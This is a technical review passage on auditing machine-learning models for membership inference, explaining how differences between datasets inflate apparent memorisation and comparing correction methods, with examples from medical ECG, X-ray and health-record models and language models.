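An auditor can also test whether a false-positive rate carries over to a new dataset. They choose the threshold using all but one source, measure the rate on the source they left out, and repeat for each source. If the attack trains on labelled non-members, they also leave that source out of the training data.

In the worked example, leaving out source D would reveal a serious problem that the pooled evaluation did not show. A 1% false-positive rate on the other three sources requires a threshold of only 0.33, and at that threshold the attack would flag 60% of the people in source D.

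Leinonen and colleagues tested the same idea on networks that diagnose heart conditions from ECGs. They trained on four sources, estimated how well the network would do on a fifth, and then checked the estimate. When they mixed the four sources and split them at random, they overestimated one network's AUC by 0.112 on average. When they left out one source at a time, the average error was −0.006, but the individual errors had a standard deviation of 0.137, so any single estimate could be far off. Five sources aren't many for this kind of test.

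In membership inference, leaving out each of the other datasets in turn estimates the false-positive rate for another outside dataset. It cannot estimate the rate for people held out of the training dataset, because the model has adapted to their recorder and to patients like them.

### What shared preprocessing removes

Auditors who pool datasets usually put them through the same preprocessing. Applying the same function to every record cannot make members and non-members easier to tell apart, by the property of total variation distance described above. It makes them harder to tell apart only if it discards information that distinguishes them, so a reversible step, such as doubling every value, leaves them as easy to tell apart as before.

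The normalisation in the ECG audit removes only each recording's mean and standard deviation, so the shape of the heartbeat, the noise and the mix of frequencies remain. Resampling does not restore the high frequencies missing from recordings sampled at a low rate.

Resampling can even add a difference. The guarantee holds only if every recording goes through the same function, but resampling fills in samples for recordings made at a low sampling rate and removes samples from those made at a high rate.

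A stricter approach filters every recording to the frequencies that all the recorders captured. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tried something similar with recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). A linear classifier could tell from an encoder's embeddings whether a recording came from a Western or a Korean dataset, with an AUC of 1.000 for all five encoders tested. With shuffled labels, the average AUC was between 0.488 and 0.506, so the classifier was not just overfitting. Limiting the signals to 0.5–40 Hz and normalising each segment still left an AUC of 0.9991.

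Mains interference and amplitude therefore can't be the whole explanation. The datasets also differed in their patients and diagnoses, and Zare doesn't claim to know which differences the classifier used.

### Chest X-rays after cropping and cleaning

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, tried to remove the known confounders before training networks to distinguish COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia. They used neither images copied from publications nor a set of children's X-rays that many earlier studies had used as negatives. They used only frontal views, converted all images to the same format, and cropped each one to the lungs to remove letters and dates in the corners.

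Their first network was trained on COVID-19 images from a German source and pneumonia images from an American one. It had an AUC of 1.00 on new images from those sources but 0.38 on images from elsewhere. An AUC that far below 0.5 suggests that the network was using cues that were associated with the opposite diagnosis in the images from elsewhere.

They also took both groups from one region of Spain, as DeGrave and colleagues did, where the two datasets had gone through the same preprocessing. The network's AUC was 0.96 on data from the same sources and 0.63 on data from elsewhere. Using more similar sources helped, but most of the network's performance still seemed to come from confounders.

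This is indirect evidence, since a network can fail on new data for other reasons. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested directly whether a network could identify which dataset a cleaned X-ray came from. They took 100,000 frontal images from each of four large datasets and gave them the same file format, compression and size. They also cropped the images to the lungs, covered the top corners with black patches and normalised each image. A network still identified the right dataset 99.28% of the time. It was right 98.96% of the time when only the lungs, heart and nearby vessels were left in the images.

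Dack and Dai then removed different kinds of information to see what the network was using. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, had done the same with three collections of web images. The table compares their results. (The X-ray figures are F1 scores, which should be close to accuracy here because the datasets were the same size.)

| What the network received | Web images (guessing gives 33%) | Chest X-rays (guessing gives 25%) |
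|---|---|---|
| Original image, or X-ray cropped to the lungs | 82.0% | 99.3% |
| Outlines of objects or organs | 73.2% | 88.6% |
| Map labelling each object or organ | 69.8% | 86.6% |
| The same pixels in shuffled order | 52.2% | 62.5% |

Shuffling the pixels of an X-ray preserves only its brightness distribution. Normalisation had already given every image the same average and spread of brightness, but the remaining differences in the distribution were still enough to beat guessing easily.

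The dataset's signature doesn't seem to be confined to one part of the image data that a filter could remove. Zeng and colleagues' network identified an image's dataset correctly 79.2% of the time from the high frequencies alone and 70.4% from the low frequencies alone. Dack and Dai's network still scored 93.7% on X-rays shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Organ outlines are particularly hard to deal with because they may reflect differences in patients' bodies or positioning, and removing those differences would also remove much of the medical content.

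These results show that cleaning leaves a shortcut available, not that every attack will use it.

Aggressive cleaning can also hide real memorisation in an audit of a finished model, because the model was trained on the original recordings and may have memorised details that the cleaning removes. If an attack's AUC falls after the auditor filters every recording, the filter may have removed a dataset shortcut or hidden memorisation. Cleaning the data before training avoids this problem, but only the developer can do that.

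Collecting both groups in the same way seems to work better than cleaning them afterwards. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect artificial changes in contrast or sharpness, then used them to look for these differences between COVID-19 and other X-rays. In COVIDx, a public dataset, the sharpness detector separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detector with 0.81. In three datasets that medical professionals had curated, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

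They also compared two diagnostic networks. The first, trained on COVIDx, had an AUC of 1.00 on its own test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three curated datasets. The second was trained on positive and negative cases from the same hospitals over the same months, and its AUC was 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 on the curated datasets. The detectors can find only differences in contrast and sharpness, so they can't show that a dataset has no shortcuts. But the second network's steady performance suggests that any other shortcuts in its training data were minor.

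## Checks and corrections when only other datasets are available

An auditor who has no held-out people from the training dataset can try to estimate how much of an attack's success comes from differences between datasets. The auditor can run the same attack on a second model and compare the results, or statistically adjust the non-members' scores to estimate how the members would have scored if the model had not trained on them.

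### Running the attack on a reference model

A reference model is one trained on none of the audited data. If an attack separates members from non-members as well on a reference model as on the audited model, its success doesn't require memorisation. Unlike a blind attack, this check detects only the dataset differences that the attack being tested responds to.

Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, used this check on models that make predictions from tables of data. The user gives the model some rows with labels and some without, and it fills in the missing labels without further training. The researchers wanted to know whether a whole table, rather than a person, had been in a model's training data.

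Their attack feeds each table to the model in many altered forms. One alteration asks the model to predict a different column. Another copies the rows to be predicted into the labelled part of the table with wrong labels, on the theory that a model trained on the table may still give the right answers. The researchers computed 678 features per table, using 20 alterations, 14 measures of the output and 11 ways of summarising the results. They then trained a classifier on tables whose membership they knew.

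They used TabPFN-2.5, which had been trained only on artificial tables, as a reference model. They repeated the procedure on it, including training the classifier, and subtracted the resulting AUC from the audited model's. The table gives the results for one of the three classifiers they tried.

| Audited model | Training data | AUC, audited model | AUC, reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
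| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 2.18 million real tables | 0.994 | 0.689 | 0.31 |
| TabDPT | 123 real tables | 0.695 | 0.611 | 0.08 |
| nanoTabPFN | 690,000 artificial tables | 0.539 | 0.497 | 0.04 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | Artificial tables, then 43 real ones | 0.542 | 0.560 | −0.02 |

SAP-RPT-1-OSS had trained only on tables with more than 150 rows, so its members were all larger than its non-members. Wahdany and colleagues removed every feature related to table size, but the attack still did much better than guessing (0.689) on a model that had trained on none of the tables. This shows that the check was needed. The TabDPT result is less secure than it looks, because the reference model had a higher AUC than TabDPT (0.686 against 0.675) when the attack used a simpler classifier.

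Subtracting AUCs is a crude comparison because an AUC can't exceed 1. If the reference model's AUC is already 0.97, even extreme memorisation can add only 0.03. In the earlier worked example, memorisation raised the AUC against other datasets by 0.02, from 0.92 to 0.94. Against same-source non-members, the same memorisation gave an AUC 0.06 above guessing.

Comparing with a reference model can also make leakage look larger. In a harder version of the test, the auditor knew only non-members and flagged tables with unusual features. The attack had an AUC of 0.652 on SAP-RPT-1-OSS and 0.442 on the reference model, for a reported excess of 0.210. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so the attack on SAP-RPT-1-OSS did only 0.152 better than guessing. Counting the other 0.058 as leakage is justified only if whatever pushed the reference model's AUC below 0.5 also affected SAP-RPT-1-OSS.

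Wang and colleagues could have run a reference-model check in their ECG audit without training a new model, because an encoder trained on one dataset can serve as a reference model for another. For example, they could have checked the perfect result on BUTQDB by running the same nearest-neighbour attack on the encoder trained on MITDB, leaving MITDB's people out of the comparison. An AUC near 1 would have shown that the attack can pick out BUTQDB's people even when the encoder wasn't trained on them.

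### What subtraction leaves behind

The opposite result would not have shown memorisation, because a reference model has had no chance to adapt to the training dataset. Suppose members score 1.4 higher on average than people from other datasets, for three reasons:

- Their recordings are intrinsically easier for any model of this kind, which adds 0.8.
- The model is familiar with the training dataset's recorder and type of patient, which adds 0.5.
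- The model has memorised the individual members, which adds 0.1.

The members' recordings are also easier for the reference model, so its gap is 0.8. Subtracting this gap leaves 0.6, of which only 0.1 is due to memorisation. Non-members from the same source have equally easy recordings and benefit as much from the model's familiarity with that source, so comparing members with them isolates the 0.1. The AUCs below assume normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 in every comparison.

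| Comparison | Gap in average score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Members and people from other datasets | 1.4 | 0.84 |
| The same, after subtracting the reference model's scores | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| Members and same-source non-members | 0.1 | 0.53 |

The 0.8 and the 0.5 both belong to the shift term of the score gap, but the reference model removes only the 0.8. A better reference model would be trained on recordings from the same source of people other than those audited, but an auditor who had those recordings could use them as non-members instead.

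An experiment by Wahdany and colleagues suggests that the part left over can be large. They trained nanoTabPFN on real tables, and their attack had an AUC of 0.92. They then trained it on artificial copies of real tables, which preserved the distribution of each column and the correlations between columns but not the original rows. The AUC was still 0.90. They conclude that the attack can detect a table's overall statistics as well as its individual rows. (They did not subtract a reference model's AUC from either figure.)

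That is reasonable when the question is whether a model was trained on a particular table. It would be a serious problem in an audit of people, because a model could carry a strong trace of a dataset without having been trained on any real person's row. Subtracting the scores of a model trained on unrelated data would not remove that trace.

Wahdany and colleagues also found that their classifier relied on largely different features for SAP-RPT-1-OSS and for the reference model. They take this as further evidence that the attack detects membership rather than differences between the tables. But familiarity with the collection would produce the same pattern, because only SAP-RPT-1-OSS had trained on tables from it.

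### Weighting the non-members

Statistical corrections try to deal with familiarity as well. Even and colleagues borrow one from medical research. If doctors mostly give a drug to younger patients, a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients mixes up the effects of the drug and of age. Researchers can correct for this by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. In membership inference, the treatment is inclusion in the training data. The procedure has three steps:

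1. Train a classifier to tell members from non-members using features of the records, without querying the audited model. For a record with features x, its output π̂(x) estimates the propensity score, which is the probability that such a record is a member.
2. Weight each non-member by the odds π̂(x)/(1 − π̂(x)), so that those resembling members count for more.
3. Subtract the weighted non-member scores from the members' average.

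With Yᵢ for the membership score of record i and n₁ for the number of members, the estimate of memorisation is

τ̂ = (1/n₁) Σ_members Yᵢ − (1/n₁) Σ_non-members [π̂(Xᵢ)/(1 − π̂(Xᵢ))] Yᵢ.

The same weights can also correct an AUC or a true-positive rate.

Even and colleagues' image experiment shows how the weights work. In it, 90% of members and 10% of non-members were clean, and the rest were noisy. With 1,000 images in each group, a clean image has a propensity of 0.9 and a weight of 9, while a noisy one has a propensity of 0.1 and a weight of 1/9. The 100 clean non-members then count as 900 and the 900 noisy ones as 100, which matches the members' mixture. The model's familiarity with clean images affects clean members and clean non-members alike, so weighting can remove the effect of familiarity that remains after comparison with a reference model.

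The weighting makes the estimate less precise. Most of the weight is on 100 images, so the 1,000 non-members are equivalent to only about 123 equally weighted ones by the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw².

Weighting depends on two assumptions. The first is that members and non-members overlap in their features. If a kind of record has a 99% chance of being a member, the few non-members of that kind each get a weight of 99, and if the chance is 100%, there are none to weight. The second is that records with the same features would have the same average score if none of them were in the training data, whichever dataset they came from.

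Even and colleagues tested the method where they also had same-source non-members to check it against:

| Experiment | AUC, uncorrected | AUC, corrected | AUC, same-source non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Language model fine-tuned on press statement titles | Above 0.95 | About 0.6 | About 0.6 |
| Simulated regression, true propensities | 0.669 | 0.562 | 0.561 |
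| Simulated regression, estimated propensities | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.561 |

(An appendix gives slightly different figures for the image classifier, with 0.75 corrected to 0.66.)

These are good results, especially for the press titles. But in the simulation, about a third of the inflation remained when the propensities were estimated instead of known. The estimates came from a few thousand records with 2,500 features each. Medical audits may have far fewer people, and their recordings may be at least as complex.

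Even and colleagues also applied the correction to Pythia-12b, a language model with public training data. On text from arXiv, GitHub and PubMed Central, where members and non-members were easy to tell apart, the correction removed most of the attack's apparent success. They interpret this as a sign that the model memorised little, which fits other research on such models, but they had no non-members from the same source to confirm it. They also had only 268 non-members for GitHub and kept just a fifth of the data for evaluation.

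### Lower bounds on leakage

Even and colleagues estimate how much a model memorises on average. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) instead look for a level of leakage that an auditor can be confident the model exceeds. Their method tests differential privacy using fixed lists of members and non-members.

A model that always gives the same output, whatever it trained on, leaks nothing about its training data. But if the known members are books published before 2020 and the known non-members are books published after 2023, an attacker can still guess membership from the books' vocabulary and topics. An audit that assumes a coin flip decided each book's membership would attribute this success to leakage from the model and wrongly conclude that the model isn't private.

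To avoid this, Cebere and colleagues split the evidence about each record in two:

log-odds of membership given the record and the model = log[π(x)/(1 − π(x))] + the model's contribution.

If training satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε, the model's contribution cannot exceed ε. An attack that succeeds more often than both parts together allow is therefore evidence that training does not satisfy the guarantee.

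The simpler correction assumes the worst case for every record. If propensities range from 0.2 to 0.8, a record's features alone can contribute up to log 4, or about 1.39, to ε. The audit therefore subtracts 1.39 from the ε it would otherwise report, even if most propensities are close to 0.5.

The other correction treats each guess separately and randomly discards correct guesses that were easy to make from the record alone. In one version, a correct guess about a record with propensity π above 0.5 is kept with probability (1 − π)/π. This probability falls from 1 at a propensity of 0.5 to 1/4 at 0.8 and 1/99 at 0.99. The auditor then compares the number of remaining correct guesses with the number the privacy guarantee would allow if membership had been random.

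Cebere and colleagues report leakage as μ, the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy. If training satisfies this guarantee with parameter μ, detecting whether a record was included is at least as hard as telling whether a number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. At μ = 0 there is no leakage, and at μ = 1 an attack's AUC is at most 0.76.

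In a simulation where the true μ was 0.67, the uncorrected lower bound rose above 0.67 as the two groups became easier to tell apart, so it was false. Both corrected bounds stayed below the true value. The worst-case correction soon gave bounds too low to be useful, while the guess-by-guess correction remained informative until the differences between the groups became severe.

### Generated non-members

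An auditor without suitable non-members could also generate some. PANORAMIA, an earlier method that Cebere and colleagues extend, trains a generator on known members and uses its output as non-members. One advantage over real data from other datasets is that the generator could learn to reproduce the signature of the members' dataset, including the traces left by the recorder.

However, generated data also carries traces of its source. When Cebere and colleagues reproduced PANORAMIA's experiment on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, classifiers could tell the real images from the generated ones with AUCs of about 0.915 to 0.975. The two sets of images overlapped too little for a useful audit, so the researchers had to develop a different generator.

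Generated text worked better. Cebere and colleagues fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and used text generated by a second GPT-2 as non-members. Classifiers separated the two kinds of text only moderately well, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.68. The corrected column gives the range across six ways of estimating the propensities.

| Passes through the training data | Lower bound on μ, uncorrected | Lower bound on μ, corrected |
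|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.725 | 0.172–0.211 |
| 75 | 1.399 | 0.498–0.577 |
| 150 | 1.856 | 0.670–0.758 |

The texts were the same each time, so a fixed difference between real and generated text can't explain why the corrected bound rose. The model also got worse on held-out text as training went on, which is a sign of overfitting. The bound probably rose because the model was memorising more of its training data.

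Generating realistic records one at a time doesn't reproduce the relationships between them. Cebere and colleagues give the example of emails, which quote one another and share participants. ECG windows are also related, since thousands of them come from one person. With only seven or 15 people to learn from, a generator might also produce near-copies of the members. An audit that used these near-copies as non-members would understate the leakage.

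### Predicting the missing scores

An auditor can also use non-members to predict what the members would have scored if they had not been in the training data, instead of weighting the non-members. The method in *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining* (Yang, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) makes this prediction in two stages.

The method first uses a separate pretrained model to convert every record into a list of features, then trains a small network on the non-members to predict membership scores from these features. Applying the network to members' features estimates how non-members from the same source would score. One version predicts the average score and adds back the random variation around it, while another predicts the whole distribution of scores.

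These predictions may be poor if the members differ a lot from the non-members, so the second stage estimates a discount:

1. Line up the non-members by how far they lie in the direction of the members.
2. Train the network on those at the far end and predict the scores of those closest to the members. The true scores are known, so the auditor can measure how much the prediction error would inflate the bound on μ.
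3. Repeat this for 50 different distances.
4. Fit a line to the upper end of these errors, extend it to the actual distance between non-members and members, and subtract the result from the bound.

Yang and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and used brightened images as non-members. At the strongest setting, the lower bound on μ was 1.51 without correction and 0.42 with it. The bound was 0.76 for same-source non-members. When most of the non-members came from a different image collection, the correction reduced the bound from 2.00 to 0.59.

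For a classifier trained on photographs, the corrected bound was 0.31 with paintings as non-members, while non-members from the same source gave 0.49. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on arXiv papers from February 2023, the two versions gave 1.37 and 1.39 with papers from three years later as non-members, while non-members from the same source gave 1.49. The corrections by Cebere and colleagues often gave bounds close to zero in the same tests.

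The method therefore seems to keep more of the real signal than its predecessors, and it erred on the safe side in these comparisons. There are several reasons for caution, though:

- Only one of the two versions may work well on a given dataset, so Yang and colleagues recommend reporting whichever gives the larger bound. Picking the larger of two lower bounds makes it more likely that the reported one is too high.
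- The "different image collection" was CINIC-10, which includes CIFAR-10 images. After the researchers removed the training images, one in eight of the images they could draw on still came from CIFAR-10's own test set. An auditor with only outside data would have none.
- In the tests with CINIC-10 and with paintings, same-source non-members scored higher than non-members with similar features from the other dataset. This is what familiarity with the training dataset would produce, and it makes the first stage overstate leakage.

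The discount is meant to cover that last error, and in these experiments it was large enough. But Yang and colleagues estimate it entirely from data the model did not train on. If scores jump for records from the training dataset, as with the 0.5 in the three-part example, comparing outside records with each other cannot measure that jump. Their guarantee requires the real error to be no worse than the errors in the practice runs, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption and hard to verify.

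### When there is no overlap

The corrections worked best where members and non-members overlapped. Even and colleagues put clean and noisy images in both groups, and press statements from two administrations share some language. In the ECG audit, the dataset determined membership, so if the features reveal the dataset, every member has a propensity of 1 and every non-member 0.

If the classifier is perfect, weighting gives every non-member a weight of zero, so there is nothing to compare the members with. In practice, auditors often limit extreme propensities, as Even and colleagues did for Pythia by keeping them between 0.01 and 0.99. With these limits, every non-member has a propensity of 0.01 and therefore the same weight, so the "corrected" AUC is identical to the uncorrected one. An auditor might take the unchanged AUC as a sign that the result was robust, when the correction had failed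 completely.

The guess-by-guess correction fails more safely, because it discards every correct guess and returns a lower bound of zero. Cebere and colleagues found this when they compared Enron emails from a language model's training data with emails from a spam collection. Classifiers separated the two with AUCs close to 0.98, and the corrected bound fell to zero. A bound of zero means the audit can't establish any leakage, but it isn't evidence that there is none.

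If the non-members lack a certain kind of record, score prediction gives only a guess at how the model treats it. Yang and colleagues simulated increasingly severe shifts between members and non-members, and neither version of their method gave a meaningful estimate when the two groups barely overlapped.

Better statistics can't solve this, because two very different models can give the auditor identical results. Suppose one model has memorised nobody but gives a high score to any recording made on the training dataset's recorder, while another has memorised every member and gives a high score only to the exact recordings it trained on. Both give high scores to all the members and low scores to everyone from other datasets. The auditor can tell the models apart only by testing people from the same source who were not in the training data.

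Cebere and colleagues prove a related result for differential privacy. If the two groups don't overlap at all, some training procedure has no privacy guarantee, yet no valid audit can distinguish it from a perfectly private one.

### Leaving the signature out of the adjustment

An auditor could hide the overlap problem by estimating propensities without the features that reveal the dataset. In an ECG audit, for example, they might adjust for age but not for the recorder.

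Suppose half the members are over 60, compared with 20% of the non-members, and that older people score 0.4 higher. The training dataset's recorder adds another 1.0 to every member's score, and memorisation adds 0.1. The gap between members and non-members is then

0.1 + 1.0 + (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.4 = 1.22.

Weighting by age reduces the gap to 1.10, which is still 11 times the true effect of memorisation, because the non-members all come from a different recorder than the members. The usual overlap checks don't detect this because the recorder isn't among the features. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the propensities are all between 0.38 and 0.72, and 1,000 non-members have an effective sample size of 640 after weighting, so the overlap looks acceptable. If the auditor adds the recorder to the features, there is no overlap, and weighting can't produce an estimate.

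Cebere and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it holds only if the estimated propensities are at least as extreme as the true ones. Underestimating overlap is therefore safe, but overestimating it can make the audit invalid. They recommend publishing the propensity model so that sceptics can try to build a better one, which in this example would only require adding the recorder.

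The choice of features can be hard to judge even when a correction works. For the press titles, Even and colleagues estimated propensities using only words that appeared in at least 13% of titles. They knew this worked only because they had titles from the same source to compare with. An auditor without those titles couldn't tell whether the omitted words mattered.

Leaving a feature out is sometimes the right choice. If each dataset has its own style of file name, the name identifies members perfectly but has no effect on a score computed from the signal. Including the name would destroy the overlap between members and non-members without removing any bias. A trace left in the signal by the recorder can also be left out if the membership score doesn't depend on it.

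An auditor can test this for some traces by imitating them. For instance, they could take non-members' recordings made at 1,000 samples a second, reduce them to 128, convert them to the encoder's usual rate and see whether the scores change. If they don't, the sampling rate probably doesn't explain the attack's success. But this works only for traces that the auditor knows about and can reproduce. An auditor can't, for example, turn a healthy volunteer's recording into the one the same person would have produced with heart failure.

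## What evaluations with held-out people from the same source find

The corrections above all estimate how members would have scored if the model had trained without them. A developer can instead hold out a random sample of people before training and see how they score. Studies that use random splits find real memorisation in medical models. This memorisation can look weak on average but is very strong for some patients.

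### Splitting people at every hospital

For a model trained on one dataset, a random split by person is enough. The design extends to a model trained on data from several hospitals:

1. At each hospital, choose a random sample of people to hold out.
2. Train one model on everyone else, from all the hospitals together.
3. Compare members only with non-members from the same hospital, then average the results across hospitals.

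When the non-members are held-out people from the same hospitals as the members, recognising the hospital no longer helps an attack. Any adaptation to a hospital's recorder also raises the scores of the people held out from that hospital.

The third step matters because pooling the hospitals can bring the shortcut back. Suppose two hospitals have equal numbers of patients, and scores at hospital A are two standard deviations higher because its recordings are easier. The developer trains on 80% of the patients at A and 20% of those at B. If the model has memorised nobody, the AUC is 0.50 within each hospital but 0.75 when the auditor pools them, because most members come from A and most non-members from B.

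Holding out the same share of people at each hospital removes this bias, but pooling the hospitals can then understate leakage. If memorisation adds half a standard deviation to every member's score and the developer trains on half of the patients at each hospital, the AUC is 0.64 within each hospital but only 0.60 in the pool. An attacker who knows which hospital someone attended can therefore do better than the pooled AUC. A single threshold would also mostly flag people from hospital A, so the auditor should set a separate one for each hospital.

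### Near-certain identification of some patients

*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, June 2026) covers seven clinical datasets. They include 21,799 ECGs and 377,110 chest X-rays, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

The attacker compares the audited model's predicted probability for a record with that of a model that never trained on the record. According to the Technical University of Munich's press release *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), an attacker needs access to the model, a copy of the record, and computers running models based on the same type of data.

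Knolle and colleagues used 200 models per dataset, so they could compare predictions for the same record from models trained with and without it. The patient, hospital and recorder are the same in both cases, so a dataset shortcut cannot cause a difference between the predictions.

TUM reports that the attacks failed for much of the data but linked some patients to a model with almost 100% certainty. Earlier studies had found little risk because they measured only the average over all patients. If an attack had an AUC of 0.99 for one patient in 100 and 0.50 for everyone else, the average AUC would be 0.505.

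Luck can't explain the near-perfect results for the most vulnerable patients here, although picking them out of a large dataset could exaggerate the risk, since some will look vulnerable by chance. With 100 models trained on a record and 100 trained without it, guessing would give an AUC within about 0.08 of 0.5 for 95% of records. The highest of 377,110 such AUCs would probably be about 0.7.

Patients from under-represented groups were especially common among the 1% at highest risk. Nature Asia's *Privacy risks from medical AI models* (2026) mentions people with rare diseases and people from racial minorities. Ntumba, writing for Imperial College London, adds groups whose data was collected differently.

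In that last group, an acquisition artefact may contribute to memorisation. For example, a recording from an unusual machine may be easier to memorise because it is unusual. The artefact then helps the attack only if the recording was in the training data, so the result still counts as memorisation.

### Later recordings of the same patients

A model might memorise one record without learning anything that would identify the same person in another. To test this, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, split each patient's records into earlier ones, which they could use for training, and later ones, which they kept out of training. They used two sets of ECGs, one of chest X-rays and one of emergency department records, each from a single hospital.

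For each dataset and type of model, they again trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, with each patient in exactly 100 of the training sets. They then tested whether the 100 models trained on a patient's data made different predictions for that patient's records than the 100 models trained without it. As a control, they divided the models at random instead and found no significant differences for any record in any dataset.

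Including a patient's earlier records in training changed some predictions for their later ones, occasionally by more than 70 percentage points. In the larger ECG dataset, the researchers detected changes in predictions for recordings made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. A shortcut based on the hospital or its equipment can't explain these changes, because the researchers chose at random which patients each model trained on.

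The ECG results also show that models can memorise training data even after strict preprocessing. Knolle and colleagues limited the signals to 0.67–40 Hz and normalised them before training.

How much a model memorised depended heavily on its type. These are the results for three models that used the emergency department records to predict outcomes such as admission to hospital:

| Model | AUC for predicting outcomes | Training records with a significant change | Later records with a significant change | Largest change in a later record |
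|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.834 | 93.53% | 2.25% | 16.7 points |
| Neural network | 0.834 | 3.61% | 0.12% | 10.2 points |
| Logistic regression | 0.825 | 0.77% | 0.04% | 1.2 points |

The random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, was no more accurate than the neural network, but training changed its predictions for about 26 times as many training records.

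A change can be significant even if an attacker could not identify the patient. The researchers compared 100 models trained with the patient to 100 trained without, while an attacker has only one model to test. Suppose that including a patient shifts a prediction by half a standard deviation. In the researchers' comparison, that shift is 3.5 standard errors, which is easy to detect. With a single model, the attacker's AUC for that record would be only 0.64. The 93.53% therefore measures how widespread memorisation was and should not be read as the share of patients at risk of identification.

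Knolle and colleagues also trained ECG models with differential privacy. When they protected individual records, there were still many significant changes, even at the strictest setting they tried (ε = 1). When they protected whole patients by keeping one record per person, at most two later records changed significantly at any setting in one dataset, and none did in the other.

A developer could use patient-level protection to check for shortcuts. It limits what a model can learn from one person, but the model can still learn from thousands of people what a recorder's signal looks like. An attack that keeps working under a strict privacy guarantee is probably detecting the dataset. If the attack stops working, the reason is less clear, because strict protection also makes models less accurate and may weaken their response to the recorder.

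### Memorisation and medical inference

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested EHRMamba2, a health-record model that learns from sequences of medical codes, such as diagnoses, drugs and test results, and can continue a patient's record. They scored 10,000 samples from the training and held-out test groups by the probability the model gave to each record's least likely codes. Members scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

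This is only weak evidence that the model is safe, because the score does not account for how predictable each record is, and an average over thousands of patients could hide a few who are easy to identify.

Tonekaboni and colleagues also tested whether the model would reveal sensitive diagnoses by giving it part of a training patient's record with the directly related codes removed. The AUC for predicting an infectious disease was 0.548 when the model had only the patient's age, and 0.742 when it had the first 50 codes. But a model can predict a diagnosis correctly without having memorised the patient's record. In one case it predicted HIV after being given a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, which might have led a doctor to suspect HIV too.

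In a more worrying case, the record described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had left the emergency department soon after arriving. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations, although nothing in the record clearly pointed to it.

To distinguish memorisation from generalisation, Tonekaboni and colleagues change a personal detail, such as age or a rare diagnosis, and leave the rest of the record unchanged. If a small change makes the sensitive prediction disappear, they treat the original prediction as memorised. In one example of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the model made similar predictions for people of similar ages, which suggests that it was using general patterns.

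This test is useful when retraining is impossible, but it can give both false positives and false negatives. A prediction may change with age for medical reasons. A model might also recognise a memorised patient from the rest of the record, whatever age the auditor enters.

Comparing training patients with held-out patients who have similar records would be more convincing. If the model predicts sensitive diagnoses equally well for both groups, it is probably generalising. A developer can find out whether it memorised a particular patient by training models with and without that patient's records, as Knolle and colleagues did.

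### Two slices from the same scan

Holding out part of each person's data controls for even more, but it tests whether particular data was in the training set rather than whether a person was. In *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) audited MedVAR, an image generator trained on 438,905 slices of CT and MRI scans from 40 datasets. They paired training slices with held-out slices from nearby positions in the same case, making 43,828 pairs.

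The best attack combined the model's losses at ten levels of image detail, which requires access to the model's internal probabilities. It had an AUC of 0.607 and caught 3.54% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Blind attacks using metadata or pixel brightness performed close to chance. Since both slices in a pair come from the same case, differences between scanners, hospitals or patients can't explain the result.

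However, the patient is a member whether the slice was used in training or held out. If training on a patient raises the scores of all their slices, the comparison cancels that effect. An AUC of 0.607 corresponds to a gap of about 0.38 standard deviations between training slices and held-out ones, assuming normally distributed scores. If training also raised the scores of all a patient's slices by one standard deviation, this test would still give an AUC of 0.607, but a comparison with slices from held-out patients would give about 0.84. He and colleagues state that they tested the slice and not the patient.

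They did hold out whole patients in another test, which looked for generated images that were unusually close to training images. Its AUC was about 0.502. But an attacker who sees only generated images has much less information than one who can read the model's probabilities, so the model may still have memorised some patients. Both tests also used the smallest of the four MedVAR versions, and Knolle and colleagues found that larger models leaked more.

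### The same attacks on matched and shifted text

*OLMo-Detect* shows how much the choice of non-members matters when the models and attacks stay the same. It uses OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data, and takes non-members from the same sources as the members. Some non-members are held-out texts, and others are texts that OLMo's developers rejected for quality. With the rejected texts, the benchmark compares non-members just below the quality threshold with members just above it.

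In the matched version, the blind attack had an average AUC of 0.50. The best of 15 attacks that needed no labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.68, and the average for all of them was 0.58. The results varied a lot between kinds of text:

| Kind of text | AUC, blind attack | Average AUC, more effective attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics from the web | 0.52 | 0.57 |
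| General web pages | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.52 | 0.88 |

On the newer OLMo 3 models, the five best attacks had average AUCs of 0.97 and 0.99 on the same school maths problems. Attacks on language models can therefore separate members from non-members almost perfectly even when the two groups' vocabulary barely differs.

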